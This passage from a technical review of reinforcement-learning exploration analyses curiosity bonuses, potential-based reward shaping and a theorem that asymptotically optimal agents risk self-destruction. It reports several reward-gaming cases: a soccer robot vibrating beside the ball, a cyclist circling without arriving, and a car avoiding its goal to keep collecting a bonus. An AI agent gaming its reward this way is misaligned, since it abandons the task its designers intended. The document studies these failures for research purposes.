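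Bellemare and colleagues suggested that this kind of bonus makes an agent explore at least as much as a bonus for information gain does. That may be true, but the agent can still obtain less evidence. In the alarm example, an agent that maximises information gain over any finite number of steps does inspect.

Empowerment also favours the display because the agent can influence it. At an active display step, the output reveals which of two groups the agent chose, so empowerment is 1 bit. At alarm steps, or when the display is off, it is zero. The long-run average is therefore

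(1 − s)/2 bits per step

This is the same formula as for the error, so the agent with the most empowerment has the least evidence. An agent that maximises discounted empowerment also never inspects, whatever its discount factor. The undiscounted total is infinite unless the agent is certain to inspect. These results apply to a version of empowerment that uses only the last observation after a fixed sequence of actions.

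Viteri and colleagues found similar failures in separate small problems for three rewards based on the agent's states. One of them, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards varied actions and unpredictable consequences. In their example, the agent can either read an unknown bit or move at random to one of two states. If it reads the bit with probability p, its reward is

−p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) · ln 2

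which is highest at p = 1/3. In the other examples, an agent rewarded for visiting its states evenly never runs the informative test, and one rewarded for acquiring distinguishable skills reads the bit at most half the time.

### Earning more by learning in steps

A reward for changes in belief avoids the attraction to noise. If q(ν) is the weight of an environment before an observation and p(ν) its weight afterwards, four such rewards are

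- information gain: Σ p(ν) · log₂ (p(ν)/q(ν))
- Brier gain: Σ (p(ν) − q(ν))²
- Hellinger: Σ (√p(ν) − √q(ν))²
- Absolute: Σ |p(ν) − q(ν)|

The Hellinger and Absolute rewards come from Orseau and colleagues' paper on KL-KSA. In the alarm example, agents with any of the four rewards and a discount factor below 1 always inspect. But Hellinger and Absolute fail in another example.

There are 16 equally likely environments, one for each string of four bits. The agent's first action determines what it will learn. FULL reveals all four bits at once. PARTIAL reveals the first three, one per step, and the agent never learns the fourth. The expected totals are:

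| Reward | FULL | PARTIAL, discounted | PARTIAL, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 1 + γ + γ² | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.06 + 0.125γ + 0.25γ² | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 0.59 · (1 + γ + γ²) | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 1 + γ + γ² | 3 |

The Absolute reward is the easiest to check because it adds up the changes in the environments' weights. FULL raises the weight of one environment from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other 15 from 1/16 to 0, a total change of 15/16 + 15/16 ≈ 1.88. Each time PARTIAL reveals a bit, half of the remaining environments lose a combined weight of 1/2 and the other half gain it, for a reward of 1. PARTIAL therefore earns 3 in total for revealing three bits, more than FULL earns for revealing all four. Anyone trying to reproduce FULL's result from PARTIAL's history can only guess the fourth bit, so the error remains 1/2 forever.

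Discounting reduces the advantage of PARTIAL because its second and third bits arrive later. Setting the two totals equal shows that the Absolute agent chooses PARTIAL when γ is above about 0.56, and the Hellinger agent when γ is above about 0.85, so with either measure, the more patient agents learn less. Agents that maximise information gain or Brier gain choose FULL for every γ up to and including 1.

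Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, explain the difference. They call a measure order-invariant if the expected total from two pieces of news doesn't depend on which comes first. If news that changes nothing is also worth zero, splitting news into parts cannot change the expected total. For a smooth measure, the test is whether its second derivative with respect to the new belief p is independent of the old belief q. Each term's second derivative is proportional to 1/p for information gain and equal to 2 for Brier gain, so both pass. For Hellinger it is √q/(2p^1.5), which depends on q, so Hellinger fails. The Absolute reward also fails, because it is a metric and no metric is order-invariant.

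Frankel and Kamenica reach the same conclusion about paying a person for news. If the payment is the ordinary distance between the buyer's old and new beliefs, the seller profits by delivering the news in instalments. The seller has no reason to delay only if the measure is order-invariant, never negative, and zero when beliefs stay the same.

Order-invariance applies to undiscounted totals. With discounting, even an agent rewarded for information gain can choose the less informative option. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 must choose between learning one bit now and waiting seven steps to learn both that bit and a second one. The immediate bit is worth 1 and the two delayed bits are worth 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96, so the agent takes the single bit and never learns the other.

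### Where information gain can be trusted

Viteri and colleagues proved that if one policy strictly dominates another, it has a higher undiscounted total of both information gain and Brier gain. The theorem holds for finitely many environments, actions and observations, provided the prior gives every environment a positive weight. It holds even if no policy can identify the true environment. It also applies to any other reward whose total is the expected increase in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs.

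The proof first shows that if two policies have nearly equal totals, and one explores at least as well as the other, each can imitate the other with a small error on average over the prior. If the list of environments is finite, a small average error means a small error in every environment. For example, with 16 equally likely environments and an average error of 0.001, the error in any one of them is at most 0.016.

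This step can fail on an infinite list, which may have no smallest weight. In the alarm example, every policy eventually earns exactly 2 bits, the entropy of the prior. An agent that didn't inspect becomes increasingly certain that the alarm will never ring, so its average uncertainty approaches zero, but its error in imitating inspection stays at 1/2. An agent maximising information gain inspects under any discount factor below 1, because inspecting gives it the information sooner, but is indifferent when there is no discounting.

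The guarantee for information gain extends to some infinite lists. The list must be compact, meaning that any sequence of environments on it contains a subsequence whose behaviour approaches that of an environment also on the list. Each environment still needs a positive weight, and the prior must have finite entropy. The alarm example fails only the compactness condition. As the alarm is set later and later, the environments approach one that is not on the list, in which inspection indicates that the alarm will ring but it never does.

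### A score for every list

Viteri and colleagues also constructed a score that ranks policies correctly for any list of environments, finite or infinite. It uses an endless list of target experiments T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, chosen so that they approximate every finite experiment the agent could perform. If ℓⱼ(π) is the error that remains when policy π has unlimited time to imitate Tⱼ, the score is

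J(π) = 1 − (w₁ · ℓ₁(π) + w₂ · ℓ₂(π) + w₃ · ℓ₃(π) + …)

The weights wⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The score is 1 for a sufficient policy and lower for any other.

Sometimes no policy is sufficient. Suppose there are two unknown bits and the agent can read only one. If it reads the first with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second. No choice of s dominates another, so the best s depends on how the two errors are weighted. The designer has to choose these weights, as with λ.

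The score is also impossible to compute in general. The proof uses two environments that differ in one bit, which the agent can reveal at any time. For any computer program, we can define a policy that runs a little more of the program at each step and reveals the bit only if the program stops. If the program stops, the policy explores as well as one that reveals the bit at once, because the criterion ignores delay. If the program never stops, the policy learns nothing. A method that could calculate the score of every such policy to any accuracy could therefore determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for all programs.

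The same proof applies to undiscounted information gain, whose total here is either 1 bit or 0. Discounting would make the total computable to any desired accuracy because distant steps would add almost nothing to it. But it would also give a policy that reveals the bit late a lower total than one that reveals it early, although the criterion treats them as equal.

### The planning study

Viteri and colleagues carried out the calculations for short histories, where they are feasible, using 22 lists of four or eight environments. They designed seven of the lists, which involve noisy sensors, delayed answers and irreversible choices, and generated the other 15 at random. Each environment had two actions and two observations. Each planner knew the list but not which environment was real, and chose the best three-step policy for its own objective.

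Two planners used the new approach. With three steps and two possible observations, the agent has to choose an action in seven situations, so there are 2⁷ = 128 deterministic plans. One planner minimised the average error in imitating these plans, and the other minimised the largest error. The test used the hardest of the 32,768 four-step plans, which none of the planners had used.

The average-error planner did better than the Brier planner on 18 lists, tied on two and did worse on two. The largest-error planner did better than the Brier planner on 19, tied on one and did worse on two. Some advantage is unsurprising, since these planners minimised the same kind of error that the test measured.

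How the errors are combined also matters. In another comparison, Viteri and colleagues minimised the largest error while requiring at least as much Brier gain as the average-error policy achieved. This policy beat the average-error policy on 15 lists and lost on six. In 21 of the 22 pairs, neither policy could fully imitate the other, so they had collected different evidence and neither was strictly better.

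A further test gave the planners more steps. It counted the lists on which a planner's policy could imitate each of six fixed three-step policies with an error of at most 0.02:

| Objective | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Brier gain | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Count bonus | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Average error | 1 | 4 | 14 |
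| Largest error | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The Brier planner did best with four steps and the new planners with five. With a stricter limit of 0.01, the Brier and average-error planners tied at nine lists after five steps. Extra steps did not always help, because the planners started over for each length. On one list, the four-step Brier policy could not reproduce the evidence from the three-step policy and had an error of 0.072.

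Viteri and colleagues designed these comparisons after looking at the cases, so the results may not hold for other lists. The policies also came from exact planning, so they provide little evidence about how the objectives would work in a learning system.

### Is all evidence worth having?

The argument for the criterion is strongest when the agent's future tasks are unknown. By Blackwell's theorem, better evidence in this sense is at least as useful for every later decision that depends on what is true. Lindley, who in 1956 proposed measuring experiments by information gain, was also interested in experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach decisions. But Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, found no general agreement on what counts as a valid measure of information.

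One objection is that the criterion doesn't account for how probable the environments are. Suppose an agent doesn't inspect the alarm machine, sees ten silent alarm steps and concludes that the alarm will never ring. Under the stated prior, an agent that waits this long before answering is right with probability 0.9995. The criterion still gives it an error of 1/2, as if it had learned nothing about the question, because it would always be wrong if the alarm rang later. A designer who trusts the prior would hardly care about the difference, but one who fears that the prior is badly wrong, as the results on dogmatic priors suggest it could be, has more reason to care.

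The criterion also does not weight evidence more heavily for being relevant to the task. Evidence has no value to a Bayes-optimal agent if it cannot change the agent's decisions, as with the sure lever that gave a reward of 0.70.

Frankel and Kamenica show that even information gain measures the value of news only for particular decision problems, such as one in which the agent reports probabilities and receives the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true outcome.

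Viteri and colleagues' results offer little evidence that the new approach helps with tasks. In an earlier benchmark, they tested how accurately one could answer yes-or-no questions about the environment from the evidence that different planners had collected. The planner that minimised imitation errors tied with the Brier planner on five of ten lists and lost on the other five.

Exploring well by this standard can also reduce the reward an agent earns from its task. Inspecting turns the display off permanently, though the agent can still invent what it would have shown. Suppose the task gave a reward of 1 whenever the display showed a symbol from a chosen group. A playing agent could earn 1 at every display step. An agent that inspected to satisfy the criterion would know whether the alarm was going to ring, but could never earn that reward again.

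## Bonuses that change what the agent finally does

An exploration bonus can keep influencing an agent after there is nothing useful left to learn. The agent maximises r + λ · i, the task reward plus the weighted bonus, and the best policy for that sum may be a poor policy for r. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) collects examples of agents that pursued an added reward at the expense of their task. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles and never arrived. Neither reward was meant to encourage exploration, but *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that exploration bonuses that persist can cause the same problem.

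### Rewards that cancel out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential φ, a number for each state that expresses how desirable the state is, and adds this reward at each step:

F = γφ(next) − φ(current)

Over the agent's whole life, every potential except the first appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

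(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) + … = −φ₀

After k steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is γᵏφₖ − φ₀. If φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term approaches zero, and the second depends only on where the agent started. The added reward therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

Suppose the cyclist's potential is 1 near the goal and 0 further away, with γ = 0.9. With a plain bonus of 1 for each approach, the cyclist gains 1 on every lap. Under potential-based shaping, an approach gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 and the following retreat gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The retreat comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to −0.9, and the lap's total is 0.

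### Information and opportunity

The original potential depends only on the physical state, so it cannot reward an agent for what it has learned. Lidayan and colleagues extended the method to the Bayes-adaptive MDP, where φ may depend on the whole history. They divide the value of a situation into two parts:

V∗(s, h) = [V∗(s, h) − V∗(s, h₀)] + V∗(s, h₀)

The term in brackets is the value of information, which compares the agent's current knowledge with its initial beliefs h₀. The last term is the value of opportunity, which is what the physical state would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing.

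The caterpillar that hatched on a weed shows how opportunity and information contribute to value. With γ = 0.95, sitting on the unexplored bush is worth about 637. The value rises to 3,000 if the bush turns out to be rich in food and falls to 394 if it is empty. Subtracting the opportunity, which is 637 in both cases, leaves an information value of 2,363 for a rich bush and −243 for an empty one. Learning that the bush is empty therefore has a negative value under this definition, even though it saves the caterpillar from staying there. Averaged over the two results, the information is worth about 18.

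Lidayan and colleagues use the split to explain what different bonuses do. Count bonuses, prediction error and information gain are proxies for the value of information. Rewards for being close to a goal and penalties for surprise are proxies for the value of opportunity; a surprise penalty marks unpredictable places as dangerous. A bonus or penalty misleads the agent when it doesn't match the real value. For example, a driverless taxi with a penalty for surprise might avoid Times Square because its advertisements keep changing, even though driving there is safe.

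### Why no other form is always safe

The main theorem is that a bonus preserves Bayes-optimality in every problem if and only if it has the form γφ(h′) − φ(h), where h′ is the history one step after h. The "if" part holds because the intermediate φ terms cancel when the discounted bonuses are summed. One condition is that the agent must not treat the bonus as evidence about the environment, since it can calculate the bonus in advance.

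For the "only if" part, Lidayan and colleagues take a bonus that differs from every such form and construct a problem in which it reverses a decision. Suppose the bonus favours action B over action A by 0.2 more than any potential can account for. The constructed problem gives a reward of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and no reward afterwards. The agent should choose A, but the bonus puts B ahead by 0.1. The published construction places this choice at the start of the agent's life. For a later choice, the problem would also have to lead the agent to the history where the bonus has this effect.

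A bonus of another form can still be harmless in a particular problem. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that such a bonus will be harmless in every problem.

### Potentials that only rise

Most learning systems practise a task in repeated episodes and end up with a fixed policy for the physical states. The potential then depends on the whole of training, so it does not return to its starting value when an episode ends. For an episode of N steps that starts at training step t, the total with shaping is

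G − φ(h_t) + γᴺ · φ(h_t₊N)

where G is the discounted task reward. A policy can gain an advantage by raising the last term.

The second theorem covers potentials that are bounded and never fall, such as the number of different states visited so far. Such a potential must eventually level off, so that after some point in training it can no longer rise by more than ε. A policy that maximises the shaped reward then loses less than ε of real reward. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length, or that the agent receives the missing part of the bonus when an episode ends early. The theorem puts no limit on how long the potential takes to level off.

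Prediction error does not meet the condition because it can go up and down. Lidayan and colleagues show how to replace it with two safe parts: an ordinary potential that measures how unfamiliar a state looks to a fixed model, and the best accuracy that the agent's own model has achieved so far on a fixed set of transitions. In a small eight-state world with a noisy television, an agent with a strong enough prediction-error bonus ended up watching the television. With the replacement, the agent found the real reward sooner than an agent without any bonus.

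### Three experiments

The first experiment allowed ten pulls on a bandit with two arms, one giving a reward with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. A training program called a meta-learner adjusted a neural network over many such problems until the network explored well by itself. At first the network tried the second arm too often. To correct this, Lidayan and colleagues used a potential equal to the number of rewarded pulls of the first arm. Training then reached low losses sooner and still arrived at the best strategy.

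They also gave the same count directly as a bonus at each step, and the network never reached the best strategy because the bonus can outweigh the gain from switching arms. If the first pull is rewarded, that arm is the worse one with probability 0.1. The agent should then switch after two failures in a row. But another pull of the same arm raises the bonus by 1, whereas switching can gain at most 0.8 in expected task reward. The agent therefore has a reason to stay with the worse arm to the end.

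The second experiment had 100 levers, and only one gave a reward, of 10. The potential, φ, was the number of different levers tried. With γ = 0.9, trying a new lever gives a bonus 0.9 higher than trying a familiar one, but it also raises φ by 1, which lowers every later bonus by 0.1. The discounted sum of those reductions is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, so they eventually cancel the extra bonus. The learning program tried more levers than it did without the bonus, and then settled on the right one.

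Another version of the agent received a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. It kept switching between the right lever and the others, which the bonus did reward. If entropy is in nats, pulling the right lever every time earns 10 per step in task reward and no bonus. Rotating through ten different levers, including the right one, earns an average of 1 per step in task reward and 23 in bonus.

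The third experiment was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley must first drive up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. It receives −1 per step until it reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues compared three rewards for distance from the bottom of the valley, each averaged over ten training runs:

- A plain bonus of four times the displacement made the car climb higher early in training, but it then learned to avoid the flag. Wherever the displacement exceeds 0.25, the bonus is larger than the cost of a step, so ending the episode means losing income.
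- The current displacement as a potential did no lasting harm, but it didn't help the car learn. The car may have been discouraged by the negative rewards it received whenever it rolled back.
- The largest displacement so far, slightly smoothed, worked best as a potential. The car reached the flag sooner and kept doing so.

These are small problems, and the designers used what they knew about them to choose the potentials. In Mountain Car, for instance, they knew that climbing either slope would help. The experiments show that the form of a bonus can determine whether an agent ends up doing its task, but finding a potential that speeds up learning still takes some knowledge of the task.

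### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed a method that needs no hand-made potential. The agent receives its usual bonuses during an episode, and at the last step the program subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1 at the first two steps of a three-step episode, the final deduction is 1/0.81 + 1/0.9 ≈ 2.35. Discounted back to the start, the deduction and the bonuses both equal 1.9.

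The proof requires that a bonus not depend on later actions, which excludes most forms of empowerment. In practice, if bonuses are always positive, the agent may also learn at first that the places where episodes end are bad, and the goal is often one of them. A second version therefore subtracts the average bonus at every step, which brings the expected final deduction to zero.

The test task was a grid in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was λ/n for the nth visit to a state in the episode. The table gives the training steps needed for a stable policy and the average length of an episode afterwards:

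| Bonus | λ = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | λ = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | λ = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million; 35.9 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Plain | 1.46 million; 37.3 | 2.88 million; 60.5 | 6.07 million; 62.0 |
| Cancelled at the end | 2.29 million; 37.1 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Cancelled, average removed | 1.67 million; 36.4 | 1.67 million; 51.8 | 1.26 million; 51.2 |

With the two larger coefficients, the plain bonus led to detours of about ten steps, and removing the average made a large difference to the cancelled version. With the smallest coefficient, the agent without a bonus ended up with the shortest route but took longest to learn it.

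Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling a bonus at the end of each episode when the bonus represents information, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. This is a good objection if the aim is to value knowledge correctly over all of training. But cancelling the bonus preserves the best policy exactly and from the start, while a rising potential preserves it only approximately and after an unknown time.

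Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues generalised the method so that the program can take back each bonus after any chosen delay. With no delay, the bonus and the deduction cancel immediately, so the agent receives nothing extra. The method works because a learner takes a while to discover that the bonus is worthless in the long run.

Long episodes seem to be harder for these methods. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried them on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. They also tried a method that reduces λ to zero during training. None did better than the plain bonus. The size of the deductions may be part of the reason. With γ = 0.99, the deduction after 640 steps for a bonus from the first step is about 600 times the bonus itself.

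Their new method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would make a worse action look better than the best one, and then only enough to prevent that. ADOPS did better than the plain bonus in the game. Its bonuses need not be differences of potentials, which is consistent with the theorem of Lidayan and colleagues because ADOPS adapts them to the particular problem. Doing this exactly would require the true values of the actions, but in practice ADOPS uses the agent's estimates, which may be poor early in training.

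### Information gain and the cost of delay

Information gain looks like a natural potential-based bonus. Let φ(h) be minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs, so that the expected information gain from a step is the expected rise in φ. But the shaping formula multiplies the new potential by γ, and information gain does not:

φ(h′) − φ(h) = [γφ(h′) − φ(h)] + (1 − γ)φ(h′)

The part in brackets cancels over the agent's life. The leftover, (1 − γ)φ(h′), is a charge at every step for the uncertainty that remains. The expected discounted total is therefore

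Ent(w₀) − (1 − γ) · E[Ent(w₁) + γ · Ent(w₂) + γ² · Ent(w₃) + …]

where w₀ is the prior and w₁, w₂ and so on are the beliefs after each step. An agent that maximises discounted information gain is minimising a weighted average of its future uncertainty, so it has a reason to learn early.

With the uncertain lever and γ = 0.9, the agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and has 0.722 bits after one pull. If it pulls at once and never again, the total bonus is 1 − 0.1 × 10 × 0.722 = 0.278 bits. If it waits ten steps first, the total is 0.097 bits, and if it never pulls, the total is zero. The total depends on the policy, so the bonus can change which policy is best.

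The leftover disappears only when γ = 1, as Lidayan and colleagues note, but then the final potential is no longer discounted toward zero. Over a finite life, the bonuses sum to φ(end) − φ(start), which is higher for an agent that has learned more. To restore the cancellation, the designer has to set the final potential to zero. The last bonus then equals the agent's remaining uncertainty, so the total is the same however much the agent has learned. Information gain in its usual form can therefore change the optimum with or without discounting.

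### Preserving the optimum or changing it

A bonus that preserves the set of optimal policies gives a perfect Bayesian planner no reason to explore more than before, except perhaps when it chooses between equally good policies. If a bonus does make the planner explore more, the planner expects less task reward under its own beliefs.

In the two-lever example, when the sure lever gives a reward of 0.60, the Bayes-optimal agent with two pulls never tries the uncertain lever. A bonus of λ times the information gain makes it try that lever if λ is above about 0.16, which lowers its expected task reward by 0.06. With potential-based shaping and the final potential set to zero, every plan receives the same bonus of λ × 1 bit, so the agent stays with the sure lever however large λ is. Such shaping therefore cannot fix the problem in Orseau's theorem, where a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring too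 soon.

Shaping can change an imperfect planner's choice. Suppose the sure lever pays 0.52 again, and an agent looks only one step ahead. Without shaping, it chooses the sure lever because the uncertain one pays 0.50 on average. Let φ be the best expected reward for the second pull, which is 0.68 after the uncertain lever pays and 0.52 otherwise. Leaving out the constant φ₀, the agent now compares 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10 with 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.04 and chooses the uncertain lever. The potential includes the value of information, which the agent does not compute when it looks only one step ahead. An agent that looks two steps ahead chooses the uncertain lever with or without shaping.

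*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that how much a learner benefits from shaping depends on its initial value estimates and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase the benefit. A constant c lowers every bonus by (1 − γ)c, so it makes no difference to a perfect planner, but it can determine whether an untried action looks better or worse than the learner's initial estimate.

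A rising potential partly solves the problem because it temporarily changes the optimum, but the incentive can be small. With γ = 0.99 and 200 steps per episode, as in Mountain Car, raising the potential by 1 is worth only about 0.13 at the start of the episode. The faster learning there probably comes more from the immediate bonuses than from this remaining incentive.

The more a designer trusts the agent's prior, the more they should prefer a bonus that cancels out and leaves the optimum unchanged. Distrust of the prior is a reason to accept a changed optimum in exchange for more exploration. BayesExp and Inq are similarly designed to explore more at the expense of Bayes-optimality.

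### A moving target

Bonuses can also disrupt learning before the agent settles on a policy. Many programs store an estimate of each action's value in each state and adjust it slightly after every experience. If the bonus shrinks with experience, these estimates are always partly out of date. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) points out that old bonuses remain in the estimates, so the agent explores too much and may go back and forth between neighbouring states. Each visit lowers the estimate for the state visited and makes the other look better.

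Their solution is to learn two sets of values, one for the task and one for exploration, and to add them only when choosing an action. The designer can then switch exploration off at any time. They tested this on a simulated taxi that has to pick up and deliver a passenger, and stopped exploration once the agent reached a target score. With separate values, the agent took 111 episodes on average to reach the target and scored 0.08 after exploration stopped. With a single set, it took 242 episodes, and its average score then fell to −33 because the old bonuses were still mixed into its estimates.

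*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) traces the instability to missing information. A count bonus is a fixed function of the state and the visit counts, but the agent usually sees only the state, so the reward for the same action in the same place seems to change for no reason. The paper's remedy, SOFE, adds the counts, or a summary of them, to what the agent observes. The agent can then learn that a place is worth visiting only when its count is low. A Bayes-adaptive MDP similarly includes the agent's beliefs in the state.

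SOFE helped in a maze where the only reward was 75 coordinated actions away. Three learning programs came close to the best possible score with SOFE, but not with the ordinary count bonus. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also compared it with DeRL, which trains separate policies for exploring and for the task, on DeepSea, a test that gets harder as the grid grows. The scores below are averages, with a maximum of about 1, for two of the learning programs they used, DQN and PPO:

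| Method | Size 10 | Size 14 | Size 20 | Size 24 | Size 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRL with DQN | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| SOFE with DQN | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| DeRL with PPO | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 | −0.01 |
| SOFE with PPO | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

With DQN, SOFE did better on the three largest grids. With PPO, the results were mixed, and most scores varied widely between evaluations. SOFE also gives the agent many more states to learn about. It makes the agent's target stable, but the distortion remains because that target is still the sum of task reward and bonus.

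The stability problem remains open for adaptive rewards in general. Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and says that the relation between how fast a reward changes and how stably an agent learns is unresolved.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, found that the same bonus can help or harm depending on the task's own reward. In one of their tasks, the agent has to find an invisible path and goes back to the start whenever it steps off. The bonus, E3B, rewards observations that are unlike the earlier ones in the same episode, and it is not potential-based. The table gives success rates without and with E3B for agents with different kinds of memory:

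| Memory | Reward only at the goal | Small penalty for leaving the path | Extra reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 5% → 1% |
| GRU | 14% → 18% | 0% → 17% | 31% → 18% |
| RetNet | 16% → 56% | 0% → 55% | 75% → 61% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% → 63% | 0% → 58% | 67% → 65% |

The penalty did not change the best policy, but every agent without a bonus failed completely, because the penalty discouraged the missteps agents needed to make to find the path. An agent can therefore fail to find the best policy even when a penalty leaves that policy unchanged. When the task already rewarded progress, E3B lowered the success rate of most agents. A second bonus, given only on the first visit to a place in an episode, did much less harm and raised GatedDeltaNet's rate from 67% to 82%. The experiment does not show whether E3B did harm by changing the best policy or by interfering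 with learning.

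## Exploration that cannot be undone

If an exploration bonus distracts an agent from its task, a designer can switch the bonus off, but this won't bring back an agent that has destroyed itself while exploring. The guarantees for BayesExp and Inq don't count such a loss, because they compare the agent only with the best policy from its current situation. Cohen and colleagues proved that these guarantees also make the loss hard to avoid. If an agent is certain to become optimal in every computable environment, then under one further assumption it will, with probability 1, either bring about any given event, including its own destruction, or lose the ability to do so.

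Leike and colleagues had already noted that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap "because they might contain hidden treasure". Researchers also knew that agents designed for low total regret fall into traps. The theorem shows that asymptotic optimality, a much weaker requirement than low regret, is also dangerous.

### What the theorem assumes

The strong version has three premises:

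- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all environments with computable probabilities.
- The true environment, μ, belongs to that class.
- μ offers no "heaven". With probability 1, the agent's value eventually stays below some level short of 1, the maximum.

This "No Heaven" assumption still allows the agent to receive the maximal reward infinitely often. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent whose reward alternates between 1 and 0 never has a value above 0.53. The assumption rules out only near-maximal reward for almost all of the effective horizon. An agent in that situation could stop exploring, because no untried plan could be much better.

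An event is "accessible infinitely often" if the agent keeps encountering a kind of situation in which it could cause the event. There must be a computable plan, a number of steps k and a fixed probability ε > 0 such that following the plan for k steps from any such situation has at least an ε chance of causing the event. A program must also be able to recognise these situations from the history. For example, a fatal fall is accessible infinitely often to a robot that passes a cliff every day, if walking towards the edge for ten steps always carries at least a 1% risk of falling to its death. By the theorem, every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense.

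### Why the agent must try everything

The proof depends on a "try everything" lemma. For any computable plan, any number of steps m and any recognisable situation that recurs forever, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

Suppose the lemma were false for a plan of one step. Then the robot might step off the path at a certain bend three times and never again, although it keeps passing the bend. Consider a second environment identical to the real one until the robot steps off there a fourth time, after which every reward is 1. This environment is computable, because a program for it needs only the real environment, the plan and a counter. Since the robot never steps off a fourth time, it sees the same history in both environments and behaves the same way.

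In the second environment, the best attainable value is 1 whenever the robot reaches the bend. By the No Heaven assumption, the robot's value eventually stays below some level less than 1, such as 0.9. It then falls short of the best value by at least 0.1 infinitely often, so the robot is not strongly optimal there, which contradicts the first premise. The same argument works for any other finite number of attempts.

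The result extends to longer plans by induction. Suppose the robot takes the first nine steps of a ten-step plan infinitely often but completes the plan only finitely often. In some computable environment, completing it once more leads to a reward of 1 forever. The robot would come within one step of that reward infinitely often without taking the last step.

Orseau's theorem about Bayes-optimal agents relies on the same kind of hidden reward.

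Proving the main theorem now takes one more step. If destruction remains accessible, the agent tries the dangerous plan infinitely often, with at least an ε chance of destruction each time, so its probability of surviving forever is zero. For ε = 0.01, the probability of surviving 100 separate attempts is at most 37%, and for 1,000 attempts it is at most about 0.004%.

The version for weakly optimal agents covers only situations that occur on a positive share of all steps in the long run. Suppose the robot can reach the cliff only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which gives it 20 opportunities in the first million steps. With a constant discount factor, a weakly optimal agent can decline all of them because the shortfalls hardly affect its average, but a strongly optimal agent can't. If the cliff is within reach on one step in every thousand, both kinds of agent eventually fall.

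### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. As they note, mental hospitals recognise that even a pen gives a person this capacity. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had a means of destroying itself.

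The word can also mislead when an agent has become safer. Suppose the robot keeps improving its armour, so that its nth fall is fatal with probability 1/(n + 1)². It then survives an endless series of falls with probability 1/2. If no available plan is more dangerous, destruction counts as inaccessible, because the risk of a fall eventually drops below any fixed ε > 0. But the robot can still move freely and may still die.

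"Destruction" is also hard to define. If it means that all future rewards are zero, it becomes inaccessible as soon as the environment starts giving every agent a tiny reward, whatever happens to the agent's body. An agent might also keep a copy of itself running on another machine, and some people would then say that it had survived. The theorem holds for every event, so it does not depend on a particular definition. Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers could count a history as destruction if they would almost certainly call it that. The theorem is therefore firmer than the slogan "destroyed or incapacitated", which depends on how one interprets the event and the loss of access to it.

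### The danger comes from the guarantee

The proof does not use an exploration bonus. Cohen and colleagues find that Thompson sampling, which has no bonus, still tries everything, as BayesExp and Inq do, even in environments that contain a heaven.

Without the guarantee, a curious agent with a fixed coefficient λ and a prior of finite entropy expects to make only a limited number of explorations that sacrifice reward. If it made 60 attempts, each with a 1% risk of destruction, its probability of surviving them all would be 0.55. An agent that watches a noisy television forever may also avoid destruction, though it learns nothing. KL-KSA avoids suspected traps until it has little else to learn, but may then enter them.

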